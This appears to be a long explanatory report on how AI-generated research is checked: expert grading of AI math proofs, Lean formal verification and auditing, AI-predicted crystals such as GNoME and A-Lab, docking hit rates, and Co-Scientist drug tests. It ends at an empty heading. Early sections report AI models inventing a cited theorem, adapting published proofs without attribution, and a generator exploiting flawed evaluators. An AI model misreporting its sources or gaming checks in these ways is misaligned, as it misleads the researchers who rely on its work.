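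Four AI systems then attempted the ten problems in late May and early June 2026. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two experts read each solution. Referees considered a mathematical gap minor if another specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. Seven problems received at least one passing solution. One solution, to a problem about random equations, took a new approach and impressed its referees.

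A common complaint was that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. In one solution, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. Another solution by the same model relied on a lemma so strong that a slightly weaker version is an open conjecture. In a third, the model wrote that a result holds everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that would be hard for a non-expert to find.

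A reviewer with limited time should start with the hardest step and the citations it depends on. Referees found missing or incorrect references in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. Two other systems adapted a published proof without citing it, even keeping the letters that label its diagrams. Their mathematics was correct, so a check for correctness alone would have passed both.

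### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant would have rejected the invented theorem, unless someone had added it as an assumption. In Lean, the author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks that every step obeys the rules of logic. The author can use anything in Mathlib, Lean's library of checked mathematics, but has to prove everything else.

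Formal proof is useful in a pipeline because a failed attempt usually produces nothing, whereas a failed prose proof still looks like a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an agent using formal proof search resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing proofs and running Lean, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

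The disadvantage of formalizing a proof is the extra work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one of the company's unreleased models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the prose proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version 1.2 million lines. Most of the difference came from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but Lean's Mathlib library did not contain.

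AI is also reducing the work of formalizing proofs. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model finished a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been working to formalize by a different route. *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, notes that this was the last theorem left on a 20-year-old list of 100 to formalize. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers in Lean.

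### When the formal statement is the wrong one

The formal statement "there is a polynomial whose value is prime at every whole number" is true, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines that uses the constant polynomial *f*(*n*) = 7. Aletheia's graders would dismiss that answer. *Statement fidelity* means that the checked statement is the intended one. Lean's kernel cannot check this, because the intended statement exists only in people's heads or in an informal text.

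A formal statement can also fail less obviously, when its assumptions contradict each other. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, found a typing error in a problem that OpenAI had published. Where the problem should have defined the function *g*, it defined *f* a second time. If *f*(*x*) equals both *ax* + *b* and *bx* + *a*, setting *x* to 0 shows that *a* and *b* are equal. If the problem also assumes that *a* and *b* differ, its assumptions are contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of the desired conclusion or of its opposite.

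A Lean statement can also be true and interesting but weaker than the result claimed in the paper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted these figures and thought the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, had the same limitation.

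Even if all the Lean code is valid, a reader who assumes that every theorem with Lean code has been checked would be wrong about one theorem in eight.

### Auditing a formal proof

The post on Buzzard's blog concludes that AI-written Lean code is valuable evidence, but only after some tests, which as of 12 November nobody had run systematically on the October release. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes such an audit of the ten proofs that OpenAI had released in August. Along with Epoch AI's method, it suggests this order:

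1. Rebuild the project from its source files and search for the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.
2. List the axioms that the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, and any other axiom is an unproved assumption.
3. Look for commands such as "native_decide", which accept the result of a compiled program without having the kernel check each step.
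4. Recheck the proof with Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. It takes the statement from a separate trusted file, so a proof can't pass by quietly changing what it proves.
5. Have a specialist read the statement and every new definition in it, and compare them with the claim in the paper.

The August proofs passed the first three tests. The word "sorry" appeared only outside the proofs, in the files that hold the statements for Comparator, where it is expected.

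A program can carry out the first four steps in any number of projects, but the fifth needs a person, and how long it takes depends on the statement. One of the October results shows that the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error. A theorem about objects that Mathlib lacks might need pages of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could make the theorem trivial.

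A statement should be tested before anyone attempts a full proof. A reviewer can ask an AI system to look for an easy proof of the statement, to prove its opposite, and to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. If the system proves a famous open problem in three lines, the problem was probably stated incorrectly. A new definition should also agree with known examples. Each statement needs review only once, so this takes less work than checking every proof. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization problems works this way, with careful review of each new problem and automatic checks of each solution.

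Lean can contain errors. A kernel bug described in an August 2026 postmortem could in principle have let Lean accept a false theorem. Epoch AI expects such false acceptances to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise, which seems right for proofs written in good faith. The risk is greater when a generator makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes, as AlphaEvolve did with its flawed evaluators. Rechecking with a second, independently written kernel reduces the risk because a false proof would have to pass both. In late November, Lean's official reference manual gained a page on how to validate a proof (Alonso, *Weekly reads*, 2026).

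Papers without formal proofs also need their dependencies checked. The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of holding. Lean traces dependencies automatically, but readers of prose papers have to trace them themselves.

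The known errors in the October release also support formal checking. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. The withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none came with Lean code. The withdrawals are weak evidence about the error rate of the other papers, because a day is too short to read all 722.

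Formalizing mathematics quickly can be risky. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalization in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Later proofs reuse a library's definitions, so a wrong definition could affect hundreds of theorems before anyone noticed.

### From 2025 to late 2026

Aletheia's counts from December 2025 now describe an earlier generation of systems. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The *Math* news page on AIAIAI.FYI lists a Lean proof and reports that checking it took under 48 hours.

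The published success rates vary widely because the problems do.

| System and date | Problems | Checker | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | AI verifier, then experts | 13 as intended, 5 apparently new |
| Chaudhuri's best agent, May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems | Lean | 9 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, May–June 2026 | 10 solved but unpublished | Referees | 5 |
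| GPT-6 Astra, about September 2026 | 68 major Erdős problems | Lean | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | 10 solved but unpublished | Referees | 7 |
| OpenAI internal model, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | Lean for some | 372, including partial solutions |

The two First Proof rows are the closest to a fair comparison over time, although they used different problems and the October set allowed longer human proofs. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system that calls several models and checks their work, went from solving 7 problems to 9. Its cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888, and the cost of OpenAI's model alone fell from $117 to $36. Every October problem was solved correctly by at least one system. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 made major errors in every submission.

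The First Proof test now deducts points for wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models in general. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees also score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This is useful because the three have not improved together. GPT-6 Astra was right on seven problems, but only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

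The counts are much lower on harder problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, to pick unsolved ones he considered difficult and significant, and he picked 68. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 in Lean, and Epoch AI used an AI system to formalize the other 18. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The failed attempts ran out of budget without producing a verified proof, so nobody had to read them.

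Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which brought the number of problems solved to five. Fourteen of the 20 attempts on those problems succeeded, while all 172 attempts on the others failed. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved.

The October release gives the largest sample. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved. That is 6% of the 4,000 problems the model attempted. OpenAI did not say how many problems were attempted to produce its ten August results.

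### Correct, and then what?

As machines certify more proofs, more of the remaining work is deciding what those proofs mean. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, argues that believing a theorem because Lean checked it is still an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such theorems but says he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them. That standard is too strict for a pipeline that only has to identify which claims to rely on. People trust calculators on authority too. But someone who wants to use a result needs to understand it, and a certificate doesn't help with that.

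Anthropic's cryptography results illustrate both jobs. Lattice cryptography protects messages with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which are supposed to be hard even for quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal Claude model. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack, three support the security of some lattice systems, and all the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems, with a running time that grows far more slowly than exponentially.

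Lean could certify the theorems about this algorithm, but not whether anyone's bank account was at risk, because that depends on how real systems use lattices and how much the attack might improve. A panel of cryptographers took on that question and had met to discuss the results before Anthropic announced them. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards based on lattices. It expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Both checks mattered because a false theorem, or a true one that people misread, could have caused a needless panic.

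The people who check an AI-generated proof sometimes also simplify it. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Their algorithm uses no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, a goal that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. Simplifying a proof is also a way of checking it, because a person has to understand what a step does before they can safely remove it.

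## Checking predicted molecules and materials

A computer can fully check a proof, but researchers eventually have to make and measure a predicted crystal or drug molecule. For a crystal, they check in turn whether it is stable, whether anyone can make it, whether the product is the predicted crystal, and whether it is new and useful. Passing one of these checks is only weak evidence that the crystal will pass the next.

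### Energy above the hull

A calculation takes fewer resources than any other check. *Density functional theory* estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms from how its electrons are distributed, usually for a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. A compound counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by regrouping into other compounds.

Suppose that elements A and B each have an energy of 0 and the known compound AB has an energy of −200 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. The atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form a mixture of AB and leftover A, with an average energy of −100 meV per atom. If the calculated energy of A₃B is −80 meV per atom, it is 20 meV per atom above the mixture and should tend to break up. If it is −120, A₃B is stable. On a graph of energy against composition, the lines joining the stable compounds form the *convex hull*, and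 a candidate's distance above them is its *energy above the hull*.

The hull includes only compounds that someone has already proposed. If A₂B is later calculated to have an energy of −180 meV, a mixture of A₂B and A is 15 meV lower in energy than A₃B, so A₃B is no longer stable.

Google DeepMind (2023) announced that GNoME, a machine-learning system that proposes crystals and estimates their energies, had found 2.2 million crystals below the hull of earlier discoveries. Only 380,000 of them, about 17%, lay on the new hull that included them all.

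A large energy above the hull is a good reason to drop a candidate, but a small one is not. Diamond, for example, lies above the hull because graphite has lower energy. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about half of the crystals in the main experimental database are stable by this test. Of the unstable ones, 90% lie within 67 meV per atom of the hull.

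The calculations also disagree with one another. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 31 predicted compounds that appear in more than one public database, 14 were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

### Can anyone make it?

A stable compound may still be impossible to make from the available ingredients because they form something else first. Schlesinger and colleagues calculated how strongly pairs of starting powders would favour a target over its competitors. They set a limit on this preference that 92% of successful published recipes met, and a similar limit of 100 meV per atom for energy above the hull. They then screened 2,673 oxides from a generative model using both limits and four machine-learning models that predict whether a material can be made.

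| Screen | Share of generated materials that passed |
|---|---|
| Energy above the hull within the limit | 40% |
| Energy and best recipe both within the limits | 16% |
| SynthNN | 14% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% |
| PU-CGNF | 77% |

The four models have a sensitivity of about 80% to 90% on materials that chemists have made. Nobody knows their false positive rates, because chemists seldom publish failures and a material missing from the literature may be untried. A model that passed every material would have perfect sensitivity, and a fifth model that Schlesinger and colleagues tried passed 98%.

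The limits are rules of thumb, so a material outside them won't necessarily fail. But 679 of the generated materials were more than 200 meV per atom above the hull, where a successful synthesis would be exceptional. The three lenient models still passed 39% to 66% of them. SynthNN's pass rate looks about right, but it accepted only 40% of the materials that met both limits. The energy calculations are probably the better screen for now. They take minutes to hours per material, compared with days for an experiment.

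### Atoms that share a position

Both kinds of screen can miss *compositional disorder*, the random mixing of different elements' atoms over the same positions in a crystal. It is common when the elements are chemically similar, and it affected much of GNoME's output. The standard calculation needs a definite atom at each position, so it describes an ordered version instead. A database can then list that version as a new compound, even though synthesis would produce a disordered one that chemists already know.

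Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined whether GNoME's stable compounds were credible, novel and useful. They picked ten of the 384,870 compounds at random and matched all ten to structures already in the experimental database, though the GNoME entries usually added artificial ordering. For example, one entry placed hafnium and zirconium in separate positions, even though they are two of the most similar elements in the periodic table. On usefulness, they found that 41,667 entries (11%) contained highly radioactive elements such as plutonium or actinium. Actinium is also scarce, with a ton of uranium yielding less than a milligram.

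Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all the claims in its paper, according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. The company said that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that placing different elements in known structures was part of the design. Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies* gives the number made as 736. These successes show that some predictions were right, but a hit rate can't be calculated because nobody counted the failed attempts. Cheetham and Seshadri did not dismiss the method and thought most of the overall compositions credible, but their main complaint was that many entries were only minor variations on known compounds.

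In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on experimental crystals to predict disorder from the chemical formula alone. It was right for 90% of the known crystals held out of its training data. It predicted that 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered, compared with 39% to 47% of the purely predicted compounds in another database, the Materials Project.

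The lower GNoME figure comes from a cautious setting that wrongly flags just under 5% of ordered crystals as disordered. If that error rate held for GNoME, at least 79% of its compounds would still be disordered. The bigger uncertainty is whether it holds, since GNoME's formulas differ considerably from those in the training data, as Jakob and colleagues acknowledge. In a cruder count that also suggests widespread disorder, *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that 86% of the 45,195 GNoME structures it considered contain two metals whose atoms are similar enough in size that they might mix.

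### The A-Lab's 41 new compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used robots to try to make predicted compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

For each target, the A-Lab's software, trained on published recipes, chose the starting powders and a heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it for eight minutes in an X-ray diffractometer. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at angles that depend on the spacing. Neural networks identified the likely compounds from the peaks. Another program then used *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.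 The A-Lab recorded a success if the target made up more than half of the sample, and otherwise tried another recipe.

An X-ray diffraction pattern can rule out a proposed crystal if a strong predicted peak is missing, but it can't confirm the crystal if something else would produce the same peaks. In Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiments, one predicted compound differed from its disordered version only in the arrangement of iron and cobalt. These elements are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the extra peaks from an ordered arrangement would have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. Even a perfect fit would therefore be almost no evidence of which version is in the sample.

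Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the A-Lab's published patterns. They looked at 43 compounds, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. Among the 36 samples that met the A-Lab's standard of purity, they found four kinds of error, with some samples having more than one:

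- For 24 samples, the prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and there was no evidence of the ordering.
- For 18, the model fitted the measured pattern so badly that it identified nothing.
- For eight, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- Three were correctly identified but already known.

One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce a diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The published fit used a disordered structure instead, and Leeman and colleagues concluded that the product was an ordinary mixed oxide of magnesium and nickel. Five other targets were variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

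Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already answered some of these criticisms when Robert Palgrave, a co-author of the reanalysis, first raised them on social media. Chemistry World (2024) reports that in December 2023 Ceder posted more data and argued that it confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

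The journal published a correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say they reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

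| Source | What counted as a success | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | A new compound | 41 of 58 targets |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | A compound new to science | 0 of 43 claimed |
| Correction, 2026 | The target or a partly disordered version of it, new to the platform | 36 of 57 targets |

The last two rows conflict less than they seem to, because a disordered compound that chemists have known for decades fails the 2024 standard and passes the 2026 one. As with statement fidelity in mathematics, the correction settles, by its own definition, what the platform made, but it does not restore the claim that made the paper famous.

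The A-Lab's verifier was suited to choosing the next recipe, where a rough answer within minutes is more useful than a careful one a month later. It was much less suited to supporting claims of discovery. Even by the corrected definition, one in ten of its reported successes was doubtful. The criteria were also lenient about disorder, because when an ordered target fitted badly, the team tried a disordered version and still counted a success if that fitted.

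A stricter final check would list every known compound that the ingredients might form, including disordered ones, and accept the new compound only if it explained the pattern better than any of them. When X-rays can't distinguish the candidates, another measurement may. For example, iron and cobalt scatter neutrons quite differently. The abstract of *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* notes that autonomous laboratories often rely on a single built-in technique, whereas chemists usually combine several. It describes using mobile robots to carry samples between instruments. The A-Lab group has also changed its analysis, and Dairaghi reports that it now refers ambiguous patterns to a human expert.

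An automated laboratory can also reject a compound that it could have made. According to the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, although 63% of the targets eventually formed. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures, and two more targets formed after people reground the samples and heated them to a higher temperature. One failed recipe is therefore weak evidence that a compound can't exist.

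### A stricter count of new compounds

In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues reported a smaller test with a stricter definition of success. For 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable, they melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and compared ordered and disordered models of every product.

| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, or another ordered one with the same composition | 8 |
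| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Some other mixed crystal | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

The data for three of the ten disordered products fitted the ordered version equally well. Three of the eight successes had been reported before. The team had used database labels to screen out known compounds, and found the earlier papers only in a more thorough search later. One of the three was in the main experimental database, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". Three of the remaining five were new by the strictest standard, which requires an ordered compound whose composition nobody had reported. The hit rate is therefore 24% if all eight successes count, or 9% if only those three do.

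Simple checks before synthesis would have avoided most of the failures. Eleven targets had less than a 20% chance of disorder according to Jakob and colleagues' classifier, lay below the hull in one database, and passed a test of whether their atoms would stay in place when slightly disturbed. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Future success rates will probably be lower than eight in eleven, because the criteria were derived from these same 34 results. Still, the checks need no new density functional theory calculations, and the classifier's predictions were useful for these unpublished crystals even though it was trained on published ones. It gave 14 targets more than a 50% chance of disorder, and none of them formed as predicted.

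The paper reviews earlier tests, which show that success rates depend heavily on the choice of targets. One team made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted in a single well-understood chemical family. Another attempted 15 sulfides and selenides in less familiar systems and made none. A third reported making 7 of 16 targets from a database, but 6 of those 7 were already known.

Generative models have had similar trouble with novelty. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals with requested properties, and its developers made one, TaCr₂O₆, as a demonstration. The product was disordered, and Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that it had the same structure as a tantalum–chromium oxide first reported in 1971. That oxide was in the data MatterGen used to check for novelty. The *MatterGen* paper describes an algorithm for recognising ordered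 versions of the same disordered compound, but this match went undetected.

The original analysis of the X-ray pattern assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the elements. With realistic vibrations, Juelsholt obtained a better fit and a composition closer to the known oxide. Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, and chemists disagree about whether a new proportion in a known mixture counts as a new material. Better properties could have made the product useful either way, but its resistance to compression, which MatterGen was meant to make high, was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known oxide. The failure may not be typical, since Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen compound that was already known, apart from some iron oxides.

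### Hit rates for drug-like molecules

Identifying drug-like molecules is less of a problem. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist quoted by Chemistry World, says that changing a molecule's composition changes its crystal structure and properties in an obvious way. It is harder to predict whether a molecule will do anything useful. In *docking*, a program fits each molecule in a digital library into a three-dimensional model of a protein and scores the fit. A laboratory then tests some of the best-scoring molecules and reports how many bind to the protein.

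The share of predicted molecules that bind their target protein depends on what counts as binding. A common measure is the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the copies of the protein, so a lower number means tighter binding. In CACHE, a series of blind challenges, teams choose molecules for a protein and an independent laboratory tests them. The first challenge, with results published in 2024, used a part of the Parkinson's-related protein LRRK2 that had no known binders. Twenty-three teams submitted 1,955 molecules, and 73 (3.7%) bound at concentrations below 150 micromolar in one kind of test.

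The teams then submitted close relatives of those 73. Only seven families of molecules bound in two different kinds of test, at concentrations between 18 and 140 micromolar. None of the seven would have counted under a 10 micromolar threshold. A single test also passes some molecules that only appear to bind, for example because they clump together, so a reported hit rate should include the number of independent tests that support it.

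Testing more molecules gives a more precise estimate of the hit rate. If 5 of 44 molecules are hits, the measured rate is 11%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 25%. With 165 hits among 1,500, the range narrows to about 9% to 13%. Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* using AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys some antibiotics. They docked 1.7 billion molecules and tested 1,521. The hit rate varied widely among random samples of a few dozen tested molecules, and settled only in samples of several hundred.

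The other reason is that laboratories usually test the best-scoring molecules first. Suppose 20% of the top 100 molecules are hits, but only 5% of the next 900. A laboratory that tests only the top 100 finds 20 hits and reports a hit rate of 20%, while one that tests all 1,000 finds 65 hits but reports a rate of 6.5%. Liu and colleagues found that better-scoring molecules were more likely to bind. Their screen was larger than an earlier one of 99 million molecules, of which researchers tested 44. It had twice the hit rate and found about 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because Liu and colleagues tested 35 times as many molecules.

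## Checking biological hypotheses in the laboratory

A molecule that binds its target protein may still not help a patient, because the protein may not drive the disease or the molecule may never reach the protein in the body. Biologists therefore check a hypothesis against increasingly realistic evidence, from published papers to trials in people.

| Level of evidence | What a success shows | What may still be wrong |
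|---|---|---|
| Published literature | Earlier findings fit the hypothesis | The findings may not replicate, and failures often go unpublished |
| Analysis of existing data | The predicted pattern exists in a dataset | Something else may cause the pattern |
| Cells in a dish | The treatment changes how one type of cell behaves | The body may never deliver that dose to the right cells |
| Organoids or animals | The effect also occurs in something closer to a human organ or body | Patients may respond differently |
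| Clinical trial | Patients do better with the treatment than without it | Other kinds of patient may not benefit |

An *organoid* is a tiny cluster of cells grown in the laboratory that contains several of an organ's cell types.

As with any other verifier, success at one level raises the odds of success at the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the drugs a system proposes would help patients, and that a cell test passes 80% of the drugs that would help and 20% of those that wouldn't. A drug that passes then has a 7.5% chance of helping patients. An organoid test with the same error rates would raise this to 25% if its errors were independent of the cell test's. The errors probably aren't independent, because cells and organoids both usually lack a blood supply and an immune system, so the two tests can miss the same problems.

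Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, two AI systems whose results appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, have reached the middle of this sequence of checks. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that both teams say their suggested treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist, which ranks its hypotheses in a tournament, to find new uses for existing drugs. They gave it 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs. They focused the laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of 30 top-ranked suggestions, favouring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells.

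In the harder second round, Co-Scientist had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, without expert feedback or outside data on which genes cancer cells depend on. Experts reviewed its list and picked three drugs, one of which, KIRA6, inhibited the leukaemia cells.

These numbers are too small to establish a success rate. Even if the tested drugs had been a random sample of the system's suggestions, three successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%, and one out of three with a rate from 1% to 91%. Experts picked the drugs to test, so they deserve part of the credit. Measuring their contribution would require a comparison group, such as five drugs that the same oncologists chose from the original list without the system's help.

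The result for KIRA6 also depends heavily on which cells were tested. The table gives the concentration at which the drug had half its maximum effect, so a lower number means greater potency.

| Cell line | Concentration (nanomolar) | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 | 18 times lower |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 | 1.25 times lower |
| TK6, control without leukaemia | 180 | |
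| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 | 4.8 times higher |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 | 9.7 times higher |

Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations "up to 18 times lower" than those that harm healthy cells, but this figure is the best of four comparisons. In two of the leukaemia lines, the drug was less potent than in the control cells, so a dose high enough to treat those cancers might do more damage to healthy tissue. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results from four cell lines, so it needs a separate test.

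The researchers also tested seven drug combinations suggested by Co-Scientist. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly strengthened one another's effects, but in KG-1a cells some combinations were weaker than expected. A result in one cell line may therefore not predict the result in another line from the same disease, let alone in a patient.

Binimetinib, one of the three successes from the first round, has already been tested in patients. In the laboratory it was extremely potent, reaching half its maximum effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia lines. But an earlier phase II trial, the stage at which researchers first look for signs that a drug works, had found limited benefit in patients. Those patients had a particular kind of mutation and had relapsed or failed to respond after many other treatments.

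Co-Scientist proposed giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients instead, whose cancer it might make more sensitive to chemotherapy. The trial does not rule this out. But when the researchers later asked for a more detailed clinical plan, the system recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, much like those in the disappointing trial. It did so because binimetinib avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines, which makes the drug safer to combine with them but no more effective against the cancer.

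### Five drugs for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz, a Stanford University geneticist who studies liver fibrosis, a scarring process that can lead to cirrhosis, compared Co-Scientist's drug choices with his own. According to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026), Peltz asked the system for three drugs and picked two himself because they featured prominently in the fibrosis literature. He tested all five on live human liver cells. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked fibrosis and promoted the regeneration of liver cells, while neither of Peltz's had any benefit. Co-Scientist's most effective drug, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring.

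Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five work and it makes no difference who suggested them, the two could be any of ten equally likely pairs. In three of those pairs, both drugs come from Co-Scientist's list, so a result this favourable to the system would occur by luck 30% of the time.

Even a perfect score for the system, with three successes out of three against none out of two, would occur by chance 10% of the time, so the comparison could not have reached the conventional 5% significance threshold whatever the drugs did. In a test three times as large, six successes out of nine against none out of six would occur by chance 1.7% of the time.

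The two lists also came from different kinds of search. Peltz chose drugs that other researchers had already written about extensively. He might have chosen differently if he wanted the most promising untested idea. Gottweis and colleagues say that they directed Co-Scientist towards epigenetic targets, the molecules that control which genes are active, and that experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses. People therefore narrowed the search both before the system named a drug and before the laboratory tested one.

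*AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) describes the organoids used for these experiments and reports testing 14 drugs in them. The results for the other drugs matter to the comparison, because two hits out of three would be unremarkable if most drugs passed the test. This doesn't weaken the case for vorinostat itself, because the organoid result, if sound, is equally good evidence whether the drug was picked by a machine, by a geneticist or at random.

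### A question with a known answer

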